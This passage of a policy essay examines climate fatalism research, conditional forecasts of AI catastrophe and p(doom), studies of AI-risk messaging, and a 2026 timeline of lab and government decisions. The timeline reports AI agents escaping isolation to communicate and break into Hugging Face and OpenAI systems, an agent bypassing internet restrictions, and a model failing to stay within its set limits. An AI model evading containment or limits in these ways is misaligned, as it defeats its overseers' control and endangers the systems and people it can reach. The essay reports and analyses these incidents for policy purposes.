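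Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that vivid descriptions of the danger may have made planting a few trees seem futile. That would be fatalism, but it does not easily explain why a letter describing one's own efforts had a similar effect. A better test would compare gloomy and hopeful messages of the same length. The falls were probably small, too, since 53.1% of the Dickens group completed all eight pages, compared with about 50.5% of everyone else.

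The gloomy message also reduced policy support among people who already doubted climate change. They are unlikely to have become fatalistic about a danger they did not believe in, and may instead have dismissed the message as exaggerated. Its effects on the left and on the right differed by only 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

In a linked study, behavioural scientists were not good at predicting the messages' effects on American participants. They predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. An adviser's intuition about which message will lead to action therefore needs testing too.

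### What later trials add about hope and efficacy

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited ways of presenting climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Since donating does not take time, unlike the tree planting in the earlier trial, this result makes it less likely that the earlier trial missed a real effect on actions that require time or money only because its participants were short of time.

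Voelkel and colleagues found little difference between supporters of the two main American parties, so the backlash on the political right may depend on the message or country. Sinclair et al. (2025) likewise report in *Reply to Loh and Ren* that they replicated some of their results, with no backlash, in nationally representative samples that included climate change deniers.

Some messages may do more to encourage collective action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) tested 17 ways of increasing public, political and financial advocacy among 31,324 Americans. Positive messages drove collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Advocacy is closer than tree planting to what most citizens could do about AI.

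Telling people how they contribute to a problem may achieve little. Environmental agencies widely promote tools that calculate a person's carbon footprint, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that this feedback did not change behaviour.

Avoiding the subject may also discourage people. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports a randomised trial in which short, positive "selfie" videos increased adolescents' hope and their sense of being able to act. Those who watched a video unrelated to climate change were the least hopeful, below even those who watched a negative climate video. The researchers suggest that ignoring the problem may be more demoralising than a gloomy video, which at least treats it as important. The finding about the unrelated video was unexpected, so it needs replicating.

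The order of information in a message may also matter. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review published in 2026, describes a study in which students read about the health benefits of cutting emissions. The message produced more hope than fear, particularly in students who had first read about the health risks of climate change. Two other studies in the review found that presenting climate change as a health issue had no effect on hope, so the evidence for this approach is weak.

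### The argument over doomism

Wallace-Wells's article "The Uninhabitable Earth" appeared in *New York* magazine in July 2017 and became the most-read piece in the magazine's history. It described what could happen to the planet and civilisation if people failed to cut emissions dramatically. In his 2019 book of the same name, excerpted by Penguin, he called the slowness of climate change a fairy tale, perhaps as harmful as the claim that it isn't happening. If he is right, the public has been underestimating the worst cases and needs to hear about them.

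*Fear Factor*, a defence of New York Magazine's "The Uninhabitable Earth" by the American environmental group the Sierra Club, calls the article essentially a thought experiment about failing to act. Many scientists complained that the article exaggerated the science. Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* collected reviews from scientists and gave the article a negative credibility rating. Crowder's *The perils of maximal climate dystopia* (2017), a criticism published by the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, compared the article's mood to lying awake in a panic at three in the morning.

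In *The New Climate War*, the climate scientist Michael Mann argues that "doomism", the message that catastrophe is coming and nobody can stop it, can serve to delay action by convincing people there is nothing they can do (cited in O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026, *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*). A fossil fuel company could benefit from this belief as much as from outright denial, since neither gives customers a reason to support restrictions.

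O'Boyle and colleagues tested how 521 people in Britain reacted to headlines on a simulated social media feed. On a seven-point scale of how manipulative the headlines seemed, participants rated doom headlines 4.4 and ordinary climate headlines 3.3. Those who had first watched a short video about emotional manipulation rated the doom headlines 5.3 and shared fewer of them. The video did not make them more suspicious of ordinary climate headlines.

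Participants who found the doom headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the environment. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that doom messages may weaken people's intentions, but every participant saw both doom and ordinary headlines, so there was no comparison group that had not seen doom headlines. Those who already cared little about climate change may have been more suspicious and less willing to act. Right-leaning participants, for instance, found even the ordinary headlines more manipulative than left-leaning participants did.

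The evidence therefore gives Mann's charge only limited support. Gloomy messages can fail to produce action that requires sacrifice and can put off sceptics, but none of these trials clearly shows that fatalism causes either effect. Experiments on readers also cannot show whether anyone spreads such messages to cause delay.

Wallace-Wells and Mann also disagree partly because they have different messages in mind. Telling people that the worst case depends on high emissions gives them a reason to cut emissions, which they don't get from hearing that it will happen anyway. A reader who remembers only the frightening details may confuse the two messages, so a writer who describes the danger frankly should also say what would prevent it.

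### How many people think it is too late

Surveys can measure climate fatalism directly. The British survey in *Attitudes to climate change risk* asked people whether they agreed that "Climate change is beyond control, it's too late to do anything about it". Even this question is imperfect, because someone could agree that governments have failed and still believe that those governments could have succeeded.

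*Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* sorted respondents aged 50 and over in England into five groups by their answers to several questions. It classed 11.1% as aware of the risk but fatalistic, and 5.8% as dismissive of it. If these figures are right, fatalists outnumber those who dismiss the danger by almost two to one among older people in England. About 62% were in the two groups engaged with the problem, so fatalism was far from the usual response to decades of warnings.

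It is harder to tell whether fatalists do less about climate change. *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* examines the belief that climate change is intractable as one possible reason for inaction. Even if people who believe this do less, the belief need not be the cause, because people who do not want to change their habits may find it convenient to say that change is pointless. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see whether they do less after becoming fatalistic.

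People can also hold both attitudes at once. In interviews for *A wise person plants a tree*, Polish participants described climate change as a lost cause and felt powerless as global emissions kept rising, yet they still found reasons for hope. A survey that allowed only one answer could class them as fatalists and fail to record what they were still willing to do.

### When partial success counts

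Climate fatalism is usually a mistake because climate damage mostly rises gradually with temperature. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the temperature rise, so that 2°C of warming causes 4 units of damage and 3°C causes 9. Preventing the last tenth of a degree then avoids 0.39 units of damage if the world would otherwise warm by 2°C, and 0.59 if it would otherwise warm by 3°C. On this assumption, each tonne of avoided emissions is more valuable when more warming is expected. A country that misses its target still has a good reason to cut emissions the following year.

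Human extinction, unlike global warming, does not come in degrees. A safety measure that almost prevents it saves nobody, and a laboratory that releases an uncontrollable system cannot make up for it with a safer one later. It could therefore become too late to act on AI, whereas it is hardly ever too late to act on climate change. Kerwin's model, in which a high enough risk weakens the case for care, fits extinction risk from AI much better than it fits rising temperatures.

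However, partial efforts can still be worthwhile when nobody knows how much is enough. Suppose preventing an AI catastrophe takes somewhere between 1 and 100 units of safety work, with every whole number equally likely. Each extra unit then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, although all the work will have been wasted if it falls short. Fatalism would make sense only for someone who knew the amount needed was out of reach.

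The contrast is also imperfect, because some parts of the climate may change abruptly once warming passes a certain point, and many of the harms from AI are gradual. Halving the number of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals would save lives. People could also hand over decisions to AI systems little by little, which would give them many chances to stop. An adviser who warns of an AI catastrophe should therefore say whether partial success would help, because an audience used to hearing about climate change may assume it would, while one thinking of extinction may assume it would not.

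If emissions stay high, governments can still build flood defences or perhaps try to cool the planet artificially, although expecting these measures to work could make people less careful about emissions. Nobody could adapt to extinction, so delaying a response to that danger may do much more harm.

The differences the trials found between kinds of response are more likely to apply to AI than the sizes of the effects. Participants had already heard a great deal about climate change, whereas many people have no settled view of AI catastrophe and could change their minds more easily in either direction. Like the experiments on HIV and Covid-19, the trials are a poor guide to how a minister would react. But they give an adviser good reason not to treat sharing a message, or even supporting a policy, as evidence that people will give something up.

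## Stating a separate estimate for each policy

Scientists who forecast severe warming usually state the emissions they assume, but people who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% rarely say what they expect governments to do. Their 10% is an unconditional forecast, which averages over everything people might do, including how they might respond to the forecast. A conditional forecast assumes a particular policy or event.

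Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 3% with strong restrictions on AI development and 13% without them, and sees a 30% chance that governments will adopt the restrictions. The unconditional forecast is

0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 13% = 10%.

A minister deciding whether to adopt the restrictions needs both the 3% and the 13% estimates. The 10% forecast describes neither option, and very different beliefs can produce it. If the risk were 9.3% with restrictions and 10.3% without them, the unconditional forecast would still be 10%, but the restrictions would lower the risk by one percentage point instead of ten.

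### When expected action lowers the estimate

Suppose several governments announce support for the restrictions, and the forecaster raises the chance of adoption from 30% to 90%. The unconditional forecast falls to 4%, below Jones's 4.9% threshold. An opponent could argue that the risk is too small to justify restrictions, but if governments rejected the restrictions for that reason, the risk would be 13%.

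Malcolm Sharpe, a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at AI Snake Oil, describes the same mistake with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid heading for the Earth, the chance of extinction from an impact would be almost zero, but they would still need to deflect it. Sharpe thinks AI is a harder case because astronomers can leave human action out of their estimates of the danger from asteroids, whereas AI exists only because people build it, and companies make it more controllable partly because customers want that. He concludes that AI has no natural "no precautions" baseline, which makes probabilities useless for AI policy. His conclusion is too strong, because a minister can compare two specified policies without knowing what would happen if nobody took any precautions.

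Some people have already lowered their estimates because they came to expect more action. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on disagreement about AI included 11 very worried people and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that six of the worried participants lowered their estimates over two months, and that three of the six gave policy responses as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern seemed to make a slowdown more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the European Union and the United States would probably pass some useful regulation. Because these lower estimates depend partly on expected policy action, it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason not to regulate.

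A forecast is self-defeating if people's response to it makes it wrong. Suppose the government will adopt the restrictions if the published risk is above 5%, and not otherwise. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the government acts and the true risk is 3%. If the forecaster publishes 3%, the government does nothing and the true risk is 13%. No single figure can be right, but the two conditional forecasts, 3% with the restrictions and 13% without them, are correct whatever the government does.

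The forecaster can publish a correct figure if the government is less predictable. For example, if each percentage point of published risk made restrictions five percentage points more likely, the forecaster could publish 8.7%. Restrictions would then have a 43% chance, and the actual risk would match the published 8.7%. The minister would still not learn how much restrictions reduce the risk.

Successful warnings can also make a forecaster look badly calibrated. If a forecaster published a 10% estimate for each of 100 unrelated dangers that match the first example, and every warning led to restrictions, about three disasters would happen instead of ten. A critic could then call the forecaster alarmist, even though the estimates were sound.

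### How to ask for a conditional forecast

"What is your p(doom) if governments regulate AI?" is a poor question, because one forecaster may imagine a reporting rule and another a worldwide ban. A useful question specifies four things:

- **The policy.** Say who adopts it, what it forbids and how anyone enforces it.
- **The date.** Say when the policy takes effect and when the forecast period ends.
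- **The outcome.** Define the catastrophe, for instance as AI directly causing the death of more than 10% of humanity.
- **The comparison.** Say what happens instead, such as today's laws staying in place.

For example, an adviser could ask forecasters to assume that by the end of 2028 the United States and China both require a licence, backed by inspections, to train any AI model with more than a stated amount of computing power. The adviser would ask for the chance of the defined catastrophe by 2050, then repeat the question assuming that neither country has such a law.

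The adviser should also ask how likely each policy is to be adopted, because the adviser can then check the answers against one another. Someone who gives a 20% chance to an event that would raise the risk to 10% cannot consistently put the overall risk at 1%, since that event alone contributes two percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey software checked for contradictions like this and prompted participants to revise their answers.

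### Finding the events that would change an estimate

Forecasters may not know in advance which conditions matter most. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the institute developed for finding them. A conditional tree branches at each event that may or may not happen and shows the probability of the final outcome at the end of each branch. In this study, the outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

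Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would greatly change their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The institute's staff turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each of 13 shortlisted questions.

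The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. A question about an event that would greatly change the estimate still scores low if the event is very unlikely. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

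With only eight raters, one person can have a large effect on such results. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely. On average, the superforecasters said this would make extinction 13 times as likely. Almost all of that increase came from one person, whose estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 10%. On average, the others would not have changed their estimates.

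A question can be very informative without pointing to a useful policy, and the reverse is also true. By the institute's measure, learning whether governments adopt the restrictions in the opening example would resolve about 4% of the forecaster's uncertainty about catastrophe. If the chance of adoption were only 1%, learning the answer would resolve less than 0.2%, because the forecaster already expects governments to refuse. The restrictions, if adopted, would still cut the risk from 13% to 3%. Value of information helps an adviser decide which questions to follow, but the gap between the forecasts with and without a policy is a better guide to which policies to recommend.

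### What sceptics and worried experts agreed on

The 22 people in the 2023 project also looked for events that would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts whom the project's funder and the effective altruism community had recommended. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

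The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. One of the best questions they found was whether, by 2030, testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups thought the answer would matter, but they expected it to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

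Some of the sceptics still took the danger seriously. One called a 1% risk high. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as they would to a 25% chance. A minister who waits for these groups to agree on one number may wait for years, but asking them about a particular policy could reveal agreement immediately.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

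The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is a good example of a comparison between policies. It gives experts' estimates of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
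| The same ability, plus safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards included measures against jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. With AI's abilities held constant, the precautions lowered the estimate by 0.85 percentage points. That equals at least 850 fewer expected deaths in the year, which a government can weigh against the cost of the precautions. The combined figure does not show how much each precaution contributes, and it is still a judgement about what would work.

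Conditions can also come true sooner than experts expect. The experts' 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI matching the top virologists. Most of them did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a separate, later survey in which the median was still 0.3%, although a forecaster might have expected it to rise to 1.5%. This survey had a different sample and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a conditional forecast made years ahead may be a poor guide to what forecasters will believe when the condition is met, because they will have learned other things by then.

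Parry and colleagues tested this more directly by surveying 77 forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

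The forecasters also said how the result of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%. Researchers could later compare this answer with how much the forecasters actually change their estimates.

### Why a conditional forecast can misjudge a policy

A conditional forecast describes what the forecaster expects in a world where a policy exists, which may differ from what the policy would cause. In the conditional trees study, superforecasters thought extinction would be 0.8 times as likely if nobody had built a well-aligned, broadly capable AI system by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned system as a sign that nobody would have built any broadly capable system, safe or unsafe. The forecast is not a reason for governments to obstruct alignment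 research.

The same problem affects forecasts about restrictions, because governments are more likely to restrict AI when it looks dangerous. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy to control, and restrictions halve the risk either way. Suppose also that governments adopt them 80% of the time if AI proves hard to control and 10% of the time if it proves easy.

| | Risk if AI is hard to control | Risk if AI is easy to control | Conditional forecast | Risk if governments always choose this policy |
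|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | 10% | 1% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| No restrictions | 20% | 2% | 5.3% | 11% |

The conditional forecasts are accurate, but they make the restrictions look harmful. If governments adopt restrictions, there is an 89% chance that AI has proved hard to control, compared with 18% if they don't. The forecast with restrictions is therefore mostly about the more dangerous case. The last column applies each policy to both cases equally and shows that the restrictions halve the risk.

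The error can also make restrictions look more effective than they are. If only competent, cooperative governments adopt them, those governments' other good decisions may lower the risk too.

An adviser can reduce the problem by asking forecasters for two estimates of the risk, one assuming that AI is hard to control and one assuming that it is easy. The adviser can also ask them to assume that governments chose the policy for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a narrow election result. The biological-risk study used a version of the first approach, specifying what AI could do before introducing the safeguards.

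This problem is also central to the debate over decision markets, in which people bet on an outcome under each possible policy and the organisers refund all bets on any policy the government rejects. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments let such markets guide their choices. But if a government used the market only as advice and still restricted AI mainly when it looked dangerous, bettors in the example above should put the risk at 9% with restrictions and 5.3% without them.

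Defenders of decision markets can reply that the problem disappears if bettors know everything relevant that the government knows by the time betting closes, because the decision then reveals nothing new about the danger. A government could also make a small share of its decisions by lottery and count only the bets on those decisions. That might work for hundreds of minor decisions, but few governments would decide by lottery whether to restrict AI. The market would also have to use a smaller disaster as a substitute for extinction, since no one could collect their winnings afterward.

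### The misuse of a high emissions scenario

Climate scientists have long used separate scenarios for different levels of emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used four in its 2013 report. The lowest would bring about 1.6°C of warming by the end of the century, and the highest, RCP8.5, about 4.3°C. The panel did not say how likely each scenario was, partly because emissions depend on political choices.

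Many researchers and journalists then treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies, even though it assumed a huge expansion in coal use. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this practice in *Nature* and argued that the policies then in place pointed to roughly 3°C of warming. Studies of RCP8.5 can still help engineers prepare for severe warming, as long as nobody mistakes them for predictions.

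People could misread estimates of AI catastrophe in the same way. If an adviser publishes only the 3% and the 13%, campaigners for restrictions may quote the 13% as the forecast, while AI companies quote the 3%. Publishing the 30% chance of restrictions beside them would make both misreadings harder. That 30% will soon be out of date if politics changes, so the adviser should date it and be ready to revise it separately from the other two.

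### Promises that depend on future evidence

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. In an if-then commitment, a laboratory might promise that if tests show its model can help novices make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that prevent this.

Suppose a sceptic sees a 5% chance that a model will fail such a test within three years, and a worried expert sees a 60% chance. Both can accept the commitment, the sceptic because it probably won't take effect and the expert because it probably will. Such a commitment suits the sceptics in the 2023 project, who tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

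If the test misses a dangerous ability, the laboratory can keep its promise and still cause a disaster. The virology result shows that a model can reach a warning level years before most experts expect, so a laboratory needs to prepare its response in advance. A laboratory can also change the promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

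### The argument over p(doom)

Yudkowsky, although famous for his pessimism, has asked people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures, which he says work socially like astrological signs. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his reasons. He wants estimates that depend on what people do, and he says two people with the same number may have completely different ideas about how AI will develop. He also thinks that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully, and that forcing a vague intuition into a percentage can distort it.

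Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty, a national law and an agreement between laboratories are very different, and noted that several weak policies might work together. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some risk, so people need to know whether "prevent" means reducing it to 10%, 1% or zero. Answering Yudkowsky's question does require people to name an action, but the question still needs to include a target probability of extinction.

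*There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"* objects instead that the term has become a badge of membership among people worried about AI, and that outsiders find it strange and easy to mock. It recommends ordinary language for general audiences, such as saying that AI is risky. But a minister who hears that AI is "risky" could take that to mean a 1% or a 50% chance of catastrophe.

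A single number still has uses. One reader replied that people had dismissed appeals to tiny chances of enormous losses as a kind of blackmail, and that the case for worrying became stronger when its supporters argued that the chance was not tiny. A government deciding whether to study AI or pandemics first can use an overall estimate as a rough guide, but it should also check whether a low estimate already assumes that other people will deal with the danger.

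The unconditional forecast is also the right one for people who cannot affect the outcome. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement wants to know how likely a catastrophe is after allowing for everything governments might do. An adviser can serve both kinds of reader in two sentences: "We put the risk at 3% with these restrictions and 13% without them. We think there is a 30% chance that governments will adopt them, which makes the overall risk 10%."

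### Whether conditional estimates reduce fatalism

A commenter on the same post against p(doom) argued that a probability that leaves out how people will respond creates "fatalistic futility", because it looks like a constant of nature. This is plausible, since a gap between 3% and 13% shows listeners that someone's action would matter, but it is an opinion. None of the trials on HIV, Covid-19, nuclear war or climate change described earlier compared a single probability with separate probabilities for each policy, and the Forecasting Research Institute's studies measured what forecasters believed, not how audiences reacted.

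The closest evidence is Hayes and Clerk's experiment, in which telling people that social distancing worked made them slightly less fatalistic about Covid-19. But the message contained no conditional probabilities, and it was about something people could do themselves, whereas most citizens can't restrict AI themselves.

A conditional estimate could make some people more fatalistic. If a forecaster puts the risk at 13% without restrictions and 12% with them, stating both figures will show how little the restrictions would achieve. A large gap may also discourage people who are sure that governments will never act. An adviser should still publish the figures in both cases, because the minister needs them to choose a policy, but should not promise that they will make anyone more hopeful.

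## Testing whether an estimate changed decisions

An adviser who publishes an estimate of AI catastrophe can fairly easily find out whether people heard and believed it. Finding out whether it changed anyone's decisions is much harder. Researchers have begun to test how people respond to warnings about AI, but nearly all the studies measure beliefs or stated support. Laboratories and governments made real and sometimes costly decisions about AI in 2026, but there is no comparison group to show what they would have done otherwise.

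### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares of MIRI argue that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before the audience asked questions. Attendees could take the same anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of the 89 people who took it both times.

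The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could move only in big jumps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

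The study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper. The survey did not ask people to give anything up or say whether they felt able to help, so even if the talk caused the whole change, someone who left determined to campaign could have given the same answers as someone who left in despair.

### Experiments with headlines and slogans

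For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned some to read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some to read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, some to read about benefits, and the rest to read no headlines.

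The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms, as critics of such warnings often say they do. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the effect did not appear in the next experiment. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

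Hoes and Gilardi also offered some participants a petition for responsible AI development, which would have been a small test of behaviour. The main text of their article covers only beliefs and omits the petition results.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by contacting their representative. Participants repeatedly saw four messages, drawn from a set of 18, and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes tested, messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst.

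Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. But their method only ranks messages against one another, so someone moved by all 18 would still have to call some of them the least compelling. People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. The researchers work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, and they cite *The Day After* as a film that changed opinion and policy, a claim that studies of its audience do not support. The survey took place in October 2025, before the events that made extinction a major news story.

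### Support for regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who think AI is riskier tend to support stricter rules, including slowing AI development and banning some systems. The finding comes from a representative 2023 survey that measured both attitudes at the same time, so it cannot show that believing in the risk caused the support. Disliking AI may lead people both to call it dangerous and to want it banned.

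*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. The researchers randomly varied whether each regulation put safety or innovation first, who enforced it, and whether it was national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety first. This preference was stronger among those who thought AI was risky, but the study did not randomise beliefs about risk, so this comparison has the same weakness as the American survey.

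They found that people with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. Most ministers and laboratory heads belong to this group, so a public survey may not reliably predict how a minister would respond.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

The most relevant evidence on behaviour comes from a study of other political causes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and try to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. A comparison group talked to an AI model about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

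In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Having the AI model concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best of eight approaches at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.

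Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. If people respond to estimates of AI risk in the same way, a new estimate might convince a sceptical minister without leading to action, and a minister who is already worried might need a plan more than a better estimate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The first experiment compared only 15 combinations of AI model and approach, so it could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.5. The researchers also paid people to take part in the conversations, and signing a petition requires giving up far less than a government does when it delays an AI project.

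### What laboratories and governments did in 2026

The decisions of 2026 were expensive enough to count as caution, but many things happened at once, so the causes given below are judgements based on the order of events and the reasons people gave.

| When | What happened | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The attack by its agents in July |
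| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic | His own view of the danger and of how companies were behaving |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei called for slower development | Incidents and public pressure |
| September | President Trump opposed a slowdown | Competition with China |
| Late September | OpenAI paused more training | Another incident with an agent |
| Late September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's safety tests |
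| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord | Public pressure and commercial interest |
| November | OpenAI agreed to admit outside assessors | Public pressure and an earlier promise |

The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* describes how OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke into both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused training to prepare its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

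The pause came weeks before any probability of extinction dominated the news, so the public debate about that number cannot have caused it. OpenAI's leaders may have had their own estimates, but those had not stopped earlier training. An incident can also create a commercial reason for caution, since another break-in might bring lawsuits or drive away customers. Singal adds that OpenAI tightly limited what METR, an outside evaluator, could examine after the attack, which makes the company's motives harder to check.

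Coxon resigned before Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. In the post announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger then publicly supported Coxon and gave his estimate.

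Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. Axios notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had put the risk at 10% to 20%, and that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going very badly a year earlier. If hearing such an estimate were enough to change decisions, they should have changed long before September 2026.

The warning was new partly because of who gave it and when. Hubinger worked on the problem at a leading company, agents had just escaped from a test, and he added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Nobody can tell how much of the reaction came from the probability and how much from the admission that there was no plan. Some people doubted the warning altogether and suspected it was marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

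The number also changed as people repeated it. The Irish Times told readers there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk in the first four years would be only about 4%. A survey that asked readers whether they had heard "the 10% estimate" would have grouped together people who believed quite different things.

On 12 September, days after Hubinger's post, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. His own estimate cannot explain the timing, because he had stated similar figures long before. The public reaction to Coxon and Hubinger more likely prompted the essay, so the 10% figure may have contributed indirectly by helping to make the danger front-page news. A shared slowdown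 would also harm Anthropic less than slowing down alone, which fits the condition it had already placed on pausing.

Politicians drew opposite conclusions from the same warnings. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and in mid-September appeared with former Trump adviser Steve Bannon at a Washington forum on AI. Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage. He could have accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe and still reached that conclusion if he thought losing the race was worse.

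OpenAI's second pause followed an incident even more closely than the first. On 20 September an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Within days, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company was pausing other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI stopped the kind of work that had just gone wrong, whereas a company worried by a general 10% estimate could have cut back anywhere.

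OpenAI also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. This is a clear case of caution, and the evidence again concerned a particular system.

The White House accord is harder to count as caution. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors cost money, but the accord did not require any company to delay a model. A voluntary agreement may also help companies avoid stricter laws. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors did not let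 the assessors stop OpenAI's work either.

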